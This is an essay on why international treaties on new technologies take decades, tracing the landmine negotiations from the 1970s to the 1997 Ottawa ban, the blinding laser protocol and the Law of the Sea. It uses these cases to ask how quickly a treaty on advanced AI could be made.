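# Why international treaties on new technologies take decades: the landmine ban, the Law of the Sea and the implications for AI

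## How a multilateral treaty is made and how its duration is counted

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among several states that binds them under international law. Governments have used such treaties to ban weapons, divide up rights over the oceans and phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some researchers now propose one for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. A frequent objection is that it would arrive too late, because diplomacy that takes decades looks useless if AI systems change substantially within months. People who raise this objection usually cite two precedents. The 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines is usually said to have taken twenty years. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a general code for the use of the oceans, took fifteen years from the first proposal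 to a finished text, and another twelve before it became binding.

Complaints that treaties take too long are common. The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* reports a worry that slow international policymaking has let technology advance faster than the institutions that should control it. The Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* similarly notes that a decade of discussions on autonomous weapons has produced few concrete results. But a treaty said to have taken twenty years may have been under negotiation for all twenty or for only two of them. These would be very different precedents for AI, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how states make treaties.

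### From proposal to negotiation

A treaty normally starts when a government proposes it to other governments. For the Law of the Sea, that government was Malta, whose ambassador, Arvid Pardo, asked the UN General Assembly in 1967 to examine the peaceful use of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction (United Nations, 2014). Campaigners and scientists can press for a treaty too, but they need a state to sponsor it. In *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) drew on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts and a close study of ten arms control treaties, and found one clear case, the landmine ban, in which non-governmental organisations had directly induced states to act. A proposal can stall because it lacks a powerful sponsor or because relations between major powers worsen. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, abandoned their discussion of a ban on anti-satellite weapons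 when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

Bennett also reports that most arms control treaties are decades in the making. That sounds like support for the pessimists, but much of the time passed without any formal negotiation. Several governments worked for some thirty years on verification for a chemical weapons ban, that is, on the means by which parties could check that others were keeping it. When the Cold War ended and a deal became possible, that work was ready. Technical preparation of this kind needs no treaty conference, and governments can do it while the politics are hopeless. (Bennett chose the ten treaties partly for their ratifications and compliance, so they are mostly successes. They say less about why other proposals died.)

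The next step is a mandate, a formal decision by states that sets out what they will negotiate, where and by when. Mandates vary widely in strength. In 2006 the General Assembly asked governments only to explore the idea of an Arms Trade Treaty, which now regulates international transfers of conventional weapons. A group of experts met, then a wider working group, and negotiations began in 2012. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, has been unable for most of three decades to agree even on a programme of work. The choice of forum is a large part of the mandate because it usually determines the decision rule.

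Officials and experts then hold preparatory meetings to sort the proposals, argue over definitions and try to produce a draft. The meetings for the Law of the Sea did not produce one, so the conference opened in 1973 with only a long list of issues and many rival formulations.

During the negotiation, delegates follow instructions from their capitals, which are often a compromise between ministries that disagree. The chair has considerable influence, deciding who meets in the small groups where most of the progress happens and often writing the compromise text. Talks stall for many reasons, such as when a government falls, a new diplomat doesn't know why the old one objected to a clause, or a delegation blocks one agreement to extract a concession on another. Bennett found that shorter negotiations succeed more often, mainly, he argues, because outside events have less time to interfere.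 The correlation could equally arise because states that nearly agree at the start finish quickly. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Bennett calls perhaps the most successful arms control treaty in existence, took many years to negotiate.

### Consensus and voting

The basic rules for making treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a United Nations handbook for drafters, explains how they work. States settle a treaty's text by adopting it, either by consensus or by a vote. A vote at a conference requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the conference has agreed on another rule.

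Under the consensus rule, a text passes only if no participating state formally objects. InforMEA, a UN information portal on environmental treaties, defines a formal objection as an oral or written statement by a delegation telling the meeting that it objects to adoption. A government with misgivings can let a text through by staying silent, which makes consensus somewhat easier to reach than a unanimous vote. However, a single government can still block adoption by objecting.

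Human Rights Watch (2022), which advocates a treaty on autonomous weapons, blames this rule for the stalemate over them in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose meetings decide by consensus. Most states there favoured a binding instrument, but major military powers repeatedly blocked it. According to Bennett's interviewees, until the 1990s governments were reluctant to block a text alone and tried to gather a group of objectors first. That reluctance then faded, making the same rule much more effective as a means of delay, which matters when comparing treaties from different periods.

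The Arms Trade Treaty shows that the decision rule alone can determine whether a text is adopted. The negotiating conference required consensus, so it failed to adopt the treaty when Syria, Iran and North Korea objected on 28 March 2013. A few days later the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to the legal commentary *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*

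States sometimes have reason to seek consensus instead of voting, because a vote cannot bind the states that lose it. Those states can refuse to ratify, and if they own most of the weapons or ships in question, the majority gains little beyond the text itself. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo, 2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office, therefore presents the choice to governments as a balance between progress and the legitimacy that comes with consensus.

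The Law of the Sea conference sought consensus but allowed voting as a last resort. Under a "Gentleman's Agreement", delegates could not vote on substantive matters until they had formally determined that all efforts at consensus were exhausted. That determination required the support of two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the states at the session. The delegates made it in April 1982 and adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.

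### Package deals and framework conventions

Negotiators also have to decide how many issues to negotiate together. In a package deal, they treat no issue as settled until they have settled all of them. This lets a state concede something it cares little about in return for something it badly needs. The method suited the Law of the Sea because coastal and landlocked states wanted different things and the issues overlapped. However, the slowest issue delays all the others. The finished convention also bars reservations (declarations by which a state exempts itself from particular clauses) except where an article expressly permits them, so a government that disliked one part could not ratify only the rest.

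Under a framework convention, states first adopt a treaty of general provisions and add specific protocols later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024), which considers the model for AI, describes it as a two-step regulatory process. The CCW has this form. A state that joins must accept at least two of its protocols and may decline the others. Three protocols date from 1980, a fourth from 1995, and an amended version of the one on mines from 1996. The ozone treaties have the same structure but moved far faster, with a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which controls specific chemicals, in 1987. The format therefore does not determine the pace, but it makes the pace easy to misjudge, because a count that ends with the framework may cover only the time taken to agree on a document with few firm obligations.

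### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Governments sign a treaty after it is adopted, but under most modern multilateral treaties a signature does not bind them to its terms. It signals that a state intends to join and obliges it, in the meantime, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that has signed binds itself by ratifying the treaty, usually after domestic approval. Parliaments and ministries, rather than diplomats, control this step, and they may have had no part in the negotiations.

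In *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, Korula (1992) treats delay at this stage as a separate problem from the difficulty of negotiating. She covers 61 environmental treaties that European countries entered into between 1972 and 1992 and measures delay as the average number of years from adoption to entry into force. The obstacles she discusses include domestic politics, worries about sovereignty and the economic sacrifices that environmental treaties often require.

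A treaty enters into force on the date it begins to bind the states that have ratified it. Its drafters have considerable control over that date because they set the number of ratifications required. A 1956 convention on slavery required two, while the statute of the International Criminal Court required sixty. Most treaties then add a waiting period, from thirty days to a year, so that governments can pass the necessary laws. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, the agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, which states adopted in June 2023, met its conditions on 19 September 2025, which set its entry into force for 120 days later, on 17 January 2026.

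Some thresholds specify which states must join as well as how many. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs all 44 listed states with nuclear research or power reactors to ratify it, and it has still not entered into force. According to the United Nations handbook, such conditions ensure that the crucial states are parties from the outset but normally delay entry into force.

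The list of parties keeps changing afterwards. A state that did not sign can accede, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Many treaties also let a party withdraw. Under the mine ban, withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over.

### Four measures of delay

The total time a treaty took combines delays with different causes, so it is more useful to count them separately. Preparation time runs from the first formal proposal for international rules to a mandate to negotiate them. Negotiating time runs from the mandate to the adoption of a text, and ratification time runs from adoption to entry into force. A treaty in force can also have a participation gap, which these periods do not measure, when the states whose conduct matters most to it have not joined.

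The 27 years often cited for the Law of the Sea Convention include preparation, negotiation and ratification. Preparation took about three years, from Pardo's proposal in 1967 to the General Assembly's decision in 1970 to prepare a full conference. Negotiation took a little over eleven years, or between eight and nine if counted from the opening of the conference. Ratification took twelve and a half years, nearly half the total, from the adoption of the text to the convention's entry into force in November 1994.

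Drafters can bring a treaty into force sooner by not requiring the largest military powers to ratify it first, but those powers may then take longer to join. The mine ban entered into force on 1 March 1999, less than eighteen months after negotiators finished it, without the United States, Russia or China. If its drafters had required those three countries to ratify it first, it would still not be in force.

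The starting date can change the answer even more. The mine ban took twenty years if counted from 1977, when the United Nations was preparing its first conference on such weapons, but fourteen months if counted from October 1996, when Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a ban by the end of the following year. The negotiation itself took about eleven months, ending when the text was ready in Oslo on 18 September 1997. For most of those twenty years, governments had not yet agreed to negotiate a ban and were either discussing restrictions on mines or not discussing mines at all.

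## Landmine talks under the consensus rule, 1971 to 1996

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, made the first proposal for international rules on landmines. In 1957 it presented draft rules to protect civilians to a conference in New Delhi. One chapter would have prohibited weapons whose effects their users could no longer control, including landmines as well as chemical, biological and radioactive agents. According to *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Mathews, 2001), too few governments supported the draft for it to become a treaty.

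The war in Indochina revived the subject, as widely publicised use of tear gas and herbicides led the UN General Assembly to pass resolutions on weapons that seemed especially cruel or indiscriminate. The ICRC was by then preparing additions to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting the victims of war, and convened government experts in May 1971 and May 1972 to discuss its drafts. At the 1972 meeting, some experts proposed that the additions prohibit or restrict napalm, fragmentation weapons, fuel-air explosives and anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close.

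### The weapons committee of 1974 to 1977

Switzerland convened a diplomatic conference in Geneva to negotiate the additions, which met in four sessions between 1974 and 1977. At the first session, delegates set up a separate committee on conventional weapons. Egypt, Mexico, Norway, Sudan, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia gave the committee a paper proposing restrictions and bans on five types of weapon, including anti-personnel mines.

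The ICRC supported the committee with two meetings of government experts, each lasting about a month, in Lucerne in the autumn of 1974 and in Lugano early in 1976. Some experts argued for total bans, while others thought bans were out of reach and wanted to restrict how armies used the weapons. The ICRC also preferred restrictions. Its vice-president, Jean Pictet, said at the end of the Lugano meeting that minor results with general agreement were far better than projects that "look dazzling on paper" but are worthless in practice. According to a United Nations report, the Lugano rules allowed the experts to make proposals and express wishes to governments but not to adopt resolutions.

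The United States, the Soviet Union and the larger members of their alliances were the main opponents of bans. They either opposed limits on high-technology weapons or argued that such limits belonged in the UN's disarmament committee. On the other side were neutral European states and developing countries. *Crimes against humanity* (2022), a New Statesman archive article by Robin Cook, a British MP who later became foreign secretary, describes the split over napalm and similar weapons as one between the countries that had typically done the bombing and those that had typically been bombed. Eric Prokosch, who took part in the talks, later wrote a history of them for the campaign group Article 36. Introducing it in *The CCW and the history of controlling conventional weapons*, Moyes (2021) writes that proposals driven by humanitarian concerns often failed or were weakened under pressure from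 militarised states.

The decision rule made this opposition more effective. Elsewhere in the conference, two-thirds of the states could have adopted a text over the objections of the rest, but Mathews notes that the weapons committee decided by consensus. The teaching text *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules* explains that before the Second World War states mostly made humanitarian treaties by majority decision, and that these treaties bound everyone else even though some great powers stayed out. Cold War disarmament talks, by contrast, usually depended on agreement between the great powers.

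By the last session, in spring 1977, the committee had not agreed which weapons to cover or whether to protect soldiers as well as civilians. The conference passed Resolution 22, which recommended that governments hold a separate UN conference on specific conventional weapons. Later that year the General Assembly called a preparatory conference and, according to a United Nations report, told it to seek "the broadest possible agreement". This mandate for what became the CCW came twenty years after the ICRC's draft rules and five years after the proposals of 1972.

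### The 1980 convention and its protocol on mines

Once governments had a mandate, they took a little under three years to produce a treaty. They held preparatory meetings in August 1978 and in March and April 1979, then a conference in two sessions, beginning in September 1979 and September 1980. The preparatory meetings received twelve proposals, based on drafts from the earlier committee. Delegates soon realized they could agree on only a few types of weapon, so they chose a framework convention and adopted it with three protocols on 10 October 1980. It entered into force on 2 December 1983.

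Protocol II covered mines and booby-traps. Its supporters had wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, but the protocol only regulated their use. Armies could not scatter mines from aircraft or artillery unless they could record the location or the mines had a mechanism that would later make them harmless. They could still lay long-lasting mines by hand, including plastic ones that are very hard to detect. Governments could also still make mines and sell them abroad.

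Even these limited rules had little effect during the 1980s, when armies and rebel groups laid mines in large numbers. The convention had only 29 parties at the end of 1991, because many developing countries thought it was not worth ratifying and several military powers did not want to be bound by its rules. It applied only to wars between states, but much of the fighting was within states. Goldblat's *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons* lists Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia, Mozambique and Somalia among the countries that had suffered greatly from mines and had still not joined by the end of 1995.

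Enforcement was also weak. Eight states, including France, Canada and Japan, had proposed a committee of experts to deal with compliance, but it did not win consensus. The convention did not require governments to include its rules in military manuals or to punish soldiers who broke them. Meanwhile, manufacturers had learned to make mines smaller and cheaper, with more plastic, and armies could scatter them from the air with much less labour.

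Mathews, a scholar sympathetic to the CCW, argues that the provisions of Protocol II were not at fault and would have greatly reduced the suffering if states had respected them. The ICRC (1994) disagreed in its report for the coming review. It accepted that many mine-layers had broken the law, but thought the convention relied too much on regulating soldiers' behaviour, which is hard to enforce. It also said that even correct use often injured civilians. The ICRC had defended modest restrictions at Lugano, but it now recommended a return to outright prohibitions for particularly cruel weapons.

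The ICRC's 1994 report estimated that about 100 million uncleared mines were killing about 800 people a month and maiming thousands. A later ICRC statement, *Review Conference of the States Parties to the 1980 Convention* (1996), gave a total of roughly 24,000 new victims a year and said that armies were laying another two to five million mines annually. These figures are not quite consistent, since 800 deaths and thousands of injuries a month would come to more than 30,000 victims a year. Mathews cites UN-based estimates of as many as 27,000 people killed or severely injured each year and up to 120 million mines in 64 countries. He adds that some later sources put the number of mines at about half the earlier estimates, but he reports no similar doubts about the casualty figures.

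### The review and its failure in Vienna

In February 1993, France asked the UN Secretary-General for a conference to review the convention. A single party could demand one only if the convention had been in force for ten years without such a conference, and the ten years ended that December. Two weeks after that, the General Assembly welcomed France's request, and 29 parties then made it jointly. The parties had gone more than thirteen years without negotiating on mines. They could have held a conference earlier if enough of them had wanted one, but there was little demand until the early 1990s.

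By Mathews's count, the review took 27 months, from the first meeting of government experts in February 1994 to the final session in May 1996. Delegates spent only about thirteen weeks of that in scheduled sessions. The experts met four times, once more than planned, because they had made too little progress on mines. They produced a draft for a three-week conference in Vienna that opened on 25 September 1995. By then about twenty states wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines. Other states opposed a ban but would accept stricter rules. A third group favoured a ban but worked on the rules because they knew a ban could not achieve consensus.

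The talks broke down over technical standards, though political questions had at first seemed the most difficult. According to the press summary in the United Nations' *Review Conference of States Parties to Conventional Weapons Convention* (1995), delegates had nearly settled by the last week whether the protocol should cover civil wars and whether anyone should check compliance. They agreed to cover internal conflicts and reduced the checks to an annual meeting at which states could report on themselves. On the technical standards, the conference president, Johan Molander of Sweden, proposed that every anti-personnel mine contain enough metal for a detector to find it, and that mines scattered from a distance destroy themselves within thirty days. States could take up to eight years to meet the detectability requirement.

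India wanted states to promise only to make their mines detectable "as soon as feasible". China wanted to exempt self-destructing mines. Russia asked for a lower reliability standard for self-destruction and up to fifteen years to comply. A press summary attributes the talks' failure to states that wanted to keep using mines they produced or owned in great numbers. India's delegate, whose proposals had included a ban on scattering mines from a distance, complained that commercial interests had played too large a role and said there was adequate agreement on all but 5 per cent of the text. China's delegate blamed the complexity of the issues and the parties' different security interests rather than a lack of time.

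Joerg Wimmers, who worked on mine clearance at the UN, was less optimistic about how close the parties were to agreement. His *International Law And Land Mines* (1996) describes almost all the important provisions as contentious. Even on India's account, the remaining 5 per cent was enough to prevent adoption under the consensus rule. Delegates agreed to resume in Geneva in January and again in April.

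### The ban on blinding lasers

The Vienna conference did adopt one new protocol. On its last day, 13 October 1995, the same governments agreed by consensus to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account by an ICRC lawyer who attended the negotiations, begins in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states with an interest in such weapons objected, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. Sweden raised the subject at the General Assembly that year and the next, also without success.

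The ICRC then held four meetings between 1989 and 1991, where experts examined whether blinding laser weapons would work and what they would do to the eye. At one meeting they compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Most participants at the last meeting favoured a new CCW protocol, but nobody knew when the parties would next hold a conference that could adopt one. France requested the review conference because of mines, and Sweden had to press hard for wording that left room for any new protocol.

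Negotiations on lasers began only in January 1995. Twenty-five countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed having any. Over the next few months it became clear that the weapons were close to production. Norinco, a Chinese company, was advertising a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted system that could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in favour of a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, the Pentagon announced that it would prohibit lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and support negotiations on them. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, calls this the reversal of a 22-year-old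 policy.

The remaining disputes in Vienna were mostly about protecting other uses of lasers. Armies relied on lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. Germany proposed banning only orders to blind people. China criticised this as too weak because it would not cover a soldier who acted without orders. In informal talks on the evening of 3 October, a few delegations agreed instead to require governments to take all feasible precautions against causing permanent blindness. They presented this to the other delegations as the only possible wording.

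The resulting protocol was a narrow ban. It prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently, even if that is only one of their functions in combat. It exempts accidental blinding during legitimate military use, including when lasers are used against optical equipment. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. Delegates intended the protocol to cover civil wars but left this out of the text because they had planned to copy the wording from the unfinished mine protocol.

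Nine years had passed since the first proposal, and about nine months since negotiations began. The protocol did not enter into force until July 1998.

### Why the same states could agree on lasers

Armies had no stocks of blinding lasers to replace, so the protocol needed no transition period. This probably mattered a great deal, because existing stocks were central to the mine dispute. States with millions of mines would have had to modify or replace them, whereas banning blinding lasers only meant giving up a future option. Cornelio Sommaruga, the ICRC's president, said in Vienna that states should ban the lasers "before the disaster begins", the news agency IPS reported.

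However, the absence of the weapons from the battlefield had also delayed the talks for years, since governments did not take them seriously. Doswald-Beck credits the news that they were close to production with ending much of this indifference. The timing was therefore favourable in 1995, when the weapons were real enough to worry governments but not yet in general use. (One exception was a laser that Britain had put on warships in the early 1980s and since withdrawn.)

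Goldblat suggests that blinding lasers also had limited military value. The evidence for this is less clear, because the United States and China had both developed such weapons. Inferring their low value from the decision to ban them would be circular. The United States may have changed its view of the risks more than its view of the weapon's usefulness. The members of Congress who wrote to the Pentagon were worried about American soldiers coming home blind, and a small, portable laser would probably have spread to many armies. According to the United Nations record of the April 1996 session, a speaker cited a recent ICRC study that had found the military effectiveness of mines limited too. Several governments remained unconvinced, and the consensus rule made their own assessments decisive.

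The laser protocol's narrow scope made it easier to accept. The United States had said it would negotiate only if the ban left out lasers used against optical equipment, and a production ban would have raised the question of verification. But narrowness alone cannot explain the difference between the two negotiations, since the mine talks were also about restrictions and had already dropped any serious verification. In the laser talks, states could separate the weapon they were willing to give up from the equipment they wanted to keep. This was much harder for mines, because the cheap, long-lasting types that did most harm to civilians were also the ones that many armies owned.

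The laser protocol also faced fewer objections. By January 1995 only the United States opposed it outright, so the US change of policy removed the main obstacle, although China's position remained uncertain until the conference opened. On mines, Russia, China and India objected to different clauses, and persuading any one of them would not have been enough. The campaign against mines was much larger, and its supporters brought petitions with 1.7 million signatures to Vienna, so public pressure does not explain the difference.

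A narrow treaty can still change what states do. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in early October, although the system was officially meant to counter optical equipment, a use the new protocol appeared to allow. Doswald-Beck also reports signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market.

### The amended mine protocol

When the mine talks resumed in January 1996, delegates spent a week on technical questions. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference on Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Concludes First Resumed Session* (1996), they proposed transition periods ranging from three to seventeen years and disagreed on whether to count from adoption or from entry into force. After another two weeks in April and May, they adopted an amended Protocol II by consensus on 3 May 1996. The table compares Molander's Vienna text with some of the rival proposals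 and the final result, as described in the press summary from Vienna and in the United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996).

| Issue | President's text, October 1995 | Rival proposals in Vienna | Adopted text, May 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | At least 8 grams of metal or an equivalent signal | India: comply "as soon as feasible"; China: exempt self-destructing mines | At least 8 grams of iron or the equivalent |
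| Self-destruction of scattered mines within 30 days | 95 per cent reliable | Russia: 90 per cent | 90 per cent reliable |
| Back-up deactivation | 99.9 per cent effective after 200 days | Russia: no time specified | No more than 1 mine in 1,000 working after 120 days |
| Time allowed to comply | Up to 8 years for detectability | Russia: up to 15 years for self-destruction | Up to 9 years |

Russia got the lower self-destruction standard it wanted. If an army scattered 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could still be live after thirty days, twice as many as under Molander's text. But the back-up requirement became stricter, and no more than ten of the 10,000 should still work after 120 days. The amended protocol also covered civil wars, required states to punish violations and forbade them to transfer prohibited mines. The transfer rule applied even to states that postponed the other requirements.

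The nine-year grace period for older mines began only when the amended protocol entered into force in December 1998. A state that used all of it could keep laying old undetectable mines until December 2007, more than eleven years after adoption. Australia's delegate said that a few states had made a long phase-in a condition of agreement. Ireland's delegate said that her government had accepted the text because it was the most that consensus allowed.

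The ICRC was also unhappy that the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996) defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person is near. It had warned in January that a weapon with two purposes might escape the restrictions. In *Third Session of the Review Conference of States Parties* (1996), the ICRC concluded that the new rules were unlikely to reduce casualties significantly.

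Support for a ban had grown during the talks. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, counted 14 countries in favour when the Vienna conference opened and 34 when the talks ended seven months later. Some of these countries had not joined the CCW, and those that had could not impose a ban on the other parties. At the closing meeting, Canada's delegate announced that his government would host a meeting in September for governments and organisations that supported a complete ban, the first step towards the 1997 treaty.

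## The Ottawa Process and the 1997 mine ban

At the end of the Geneva talks, Canada had announced a further meeting, which it held in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. Fifty governments took part, and another 24, including Russia, India and Israel, sent observers. The participants struggled to agree even on a non-binding declaration. But in his closing speech Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, asked all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The request surprised the delegates, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), written by two members of the ICRC's delegation to the later negotiations. Only about fifty governments publicly supported a ban at the time, and many diplomats thought the rules they had agreed in May were the strictest they could achieve.

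The talks that followed, known as the Ottawa Process, are the best-known example of a like-minded process, in which states that already agree on the aim negotiate outside the standing forum.

### From the challenge to entry into force

Austria already had a draft, which one of its diplomats, Werner Ehrlich, had begun in April 1996 out of frustration with the review of the CCW. Most governments in Ottawa considered it premature, but in November Austria circulated a version that banned anti-personnel mines completely. It gave governments one year to destroy their stockpiles and five years to clear mines already in the ground. On 10 December the UN General Assembly urged states to complete such a treaty as soon as possible, with ten abstentions and no votes against.

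The main threat to the Ottawa Process was a rival forum, the Conference on Disarmament, where any member could block a ban under the consensus rule. In January 1997 the United States announced that it would seek a ban there, and Britain and France also preferred that forum at first. The Conference's members could not agree how to begin. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) cites sources close to Canada who said that Canada wanted this deadlock to last until its own treaty was ready. France joined the Ottawa Process at the end of April and Britain in May.

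The table lists attendance at each meeting. Two of the totals vary by source. Maslen and Herby count 156 states in Brussels, while *Adoption of the Convention*, a history by the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's secretariat, gives 154. Maslen and Herby count 121 signatures in Ottawa, while Disarmament Diplomacy's *Ottawa Landmines Convention* (1997) lists 123.

| Date | Place | Governments | Result |
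|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 October 1996 | Ottawa | 50, plus 24 observers | Axworthy's deadline |
| 12–14 February 1997 | Vienna | 111 | Comments on the first Austrian draft |
| 24–25 April 1997 | Bonn | 121 | Debate on verification, no agreement |
| 24–27 June 1997 | Brussels | 154 or 156 | 97 endorsed the aim and the draft |
| 1–18 September 1997 | Oslo | 90, plus 32 observers | Adoption of the treaty |
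| 3–4 December 1997 | Ottawa | About 150 | 121 to 123 signatures |

In Vienna, several governments said one year was too short to destroy stockpiles, and some pointed out that clearing the worst-affected countries could take decades. Austria's second draft, issued on 14 March, allowed three years for destroying stockpiles and ten for clearing minefields. It also removed "primarily" from the definition of an anti-personnel mine, which closed the loophole in the 1996 rules that had worried the ICRC. Austria produced a third draft on 14 May, after the Bonn meeting on verification. The states that signed the Brussels Declaration in June sent this draft to Oslo for final negotiation.

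The Oslo conference opened the day after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, and the press followed it closely. Delegates proposed at least 57 amendments. They extended the deadline for destroying stockpiles to four years and let heavily mined countries request extensions of up to ten years at a time to clear their mines. They agreed on the text on 17 September and adopted it the next day, before the scheduled three weeks were up.

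The treaty bans its parties from ever using, developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, or helping anyone else do so. It covers improvised devices that work as anti-personnel mines, but not anti-vehicle mines. Parties able to do so must help others clear mines and care for survivors.

Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified the treaty on the day they signed it. The treaty needed forty ratifications to enter into force, though some delegates in Oslo had wanted fewer and others more. In December 1997, Axworthy suggested aiming for forty within a year. The fortieth ratification came in September 1998, less than ten months later, and the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999.

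### How the organisers saved time

Axworthy set the deadline before anyone had agreed on a text, and Canada promised to open a treaty for signature in December 1997 even if few states came. Reluctant governments therefore had less to gain by waiting than in most negotiations, where the others would rather concede something than go home with nothing. Governments that wanted changes had to win them by September. The date also weakened the rival forum, the Conference on Disarmament. In August, the official it had appointed to find a way forward on mines said there was little point in deciding anything before the outcome in Ottawa was known.

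Austria wrote all three drafts in about six months. Other governments commented, but they did not have to merge competing texts. Much of the language was already familiar because Austria drew on existing agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention. The definition of "transfer" was identical to the one in the CCW's amended mine protocol, which had taken it from a UN arms register. The drafters could therefore reuse many components from the earlier talks, which had failed to produce a ban.

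Norway, as host, allowed only states that had endorsed the Brussels Declaration to vote in Oslo. The declaration called for a comprehensive ban, so delegates didn't have to debate whether there should be one. The requirement was fairly easy to meet, since a government only had to say it supported the aim. The United States, Japan, Spain and Venezuela all took part while still wanting exceptions or delays.

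The voting rule made such exceptions hard to obtain. If delegates in Oslo could not reach consensus, they could decide by a two-thirds majority, so 31 of the 90 participants could defeat an amendment. Under the consensus rule, a single state could have prevented a strong text. The African states, which made up about a third of the participants, opposed any weakening of the ban. Some of them, such as Angola and Mozambique, were among the most heavily mined countries in the world. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, never called a vote. He and his colleagues judged where the majority stood, and delegates knew how a vote would turn out.

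Keeping verification light removed another possible cause of delay. Germany wanted checks close to those in disarmament treaties, while Mexico at first opposed any verification. The ICRC favoured independent investigations but urged states not to let the issue delay the ban, because governments had largely respected earlier humanitarian weapons bans that lacked verification. Norway, Sweden and Switzerland thought detailed checks might discourage states from joining.

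The compromise relies mainly on governments reporting on themselves each year. If one party suspects another, it can ask for an explanation, and the accused state has 28 days to reply. A meeting of the parties can then decide by majority vote to send a fact-finding mission for up to 14 days, with at least 72 hours' notice. A senior diplomat who had not been in Oslo told Velin that the treaty provided no reliable way to detect production, smuggling or hidden stocks, because mines are small and easy to make. Another official thought the loose rules would set a bad precedent and amount to telling Russia, China and India to "go away".

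Much of the political work had also come before the negotiation. Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 and spent four years persuading governments to support a ban. Belgium passed the first national law against the weapon in 1995. The campaign attended the Oslo conference as an observer, and at least four governments included representatives of non-governmental organisations in their delegations. Even so, the campaign's coordinator, Jody Williams, did not expect the result. She recalled a dinner after Axworthy's speech at which campaigners and a Canadian official bet on how many states would sign, with the highest guess at about 75.

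Nobody can say how much time each method saved, because the organisers used them all at once. The years of campaigning and the CCW talks were probably necessary too, because if Axworthy had made the same offer in 1992, he would have had few supporters and no draft treaty.

### The exceptions the United States wanted

The United States joined the process on 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had set out five conditions in a letter to other foreign ministers: an exception for Korea, permission to keep weapons that mixed anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, a transition period, stronger verification and a right to withdraw when a country's supreme interests were at risk.

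The Korean exception would have allowed mines to remain in use on the Korean peninsula, where American troops were helping to defend the South. The American text exempted activities in support of a United Nations command that had concluded a military armistice, without naming Korea. Delegates discussed the exception at length, in and outside the conference hall, and rejected it.

The mixed systems were packs of mines that aircraft dropped over an area to stop tanks. They included anti-personnel mines, which made it dangerous for soldiers to clear the anti-tank mines by hand. The treaty already allowed anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices, which set off a mine when someone tampers with it. The American delegation therefore proposed to count an anti-personnel mine lying near an anti-tank mine as an anti-handling device. One negotiator compared this to painting the word "dog" on a cow.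 Rejecting the proposal did treat armies differently, however, since those whose anti-tank mines had built-in devices could keep them.

The United States offered two versions of the transition period. In one, the treaty would have entered into force only after sixty countries had ratified it, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and at least three-quarters of the historic producers and users of mines. This would have given Russia and China a veto. In the other, a state could have postponed some of its obligations for nine years. Jean Chrétien, the Canadian prime minister, telephoned President Clinton late one night to suggest dropping everything except a long deferral. His suggestion angered the campaign and the firmest supporters of a ban. Delegates considered a general transition period but dropped it after the American delegation found the version on offer too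 weak.

Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted parts of the American position, and Japan also wanted a deferral. But most delegations worried that one exception would lead to others. Venezuela, for example, had asked for the right to use mines when a country's security was seriously threatened, which could have covered almost any war. Delegates also believed that China and Russia would refuse any clear ban, so weakening the treaty for the United States would not have brought them in. They were willing to give states more time to destroy stocks and clear land, but a deferral on use would have let states keep laying mines after joining. The United States left the conference on its last working day rather than lose a vote.

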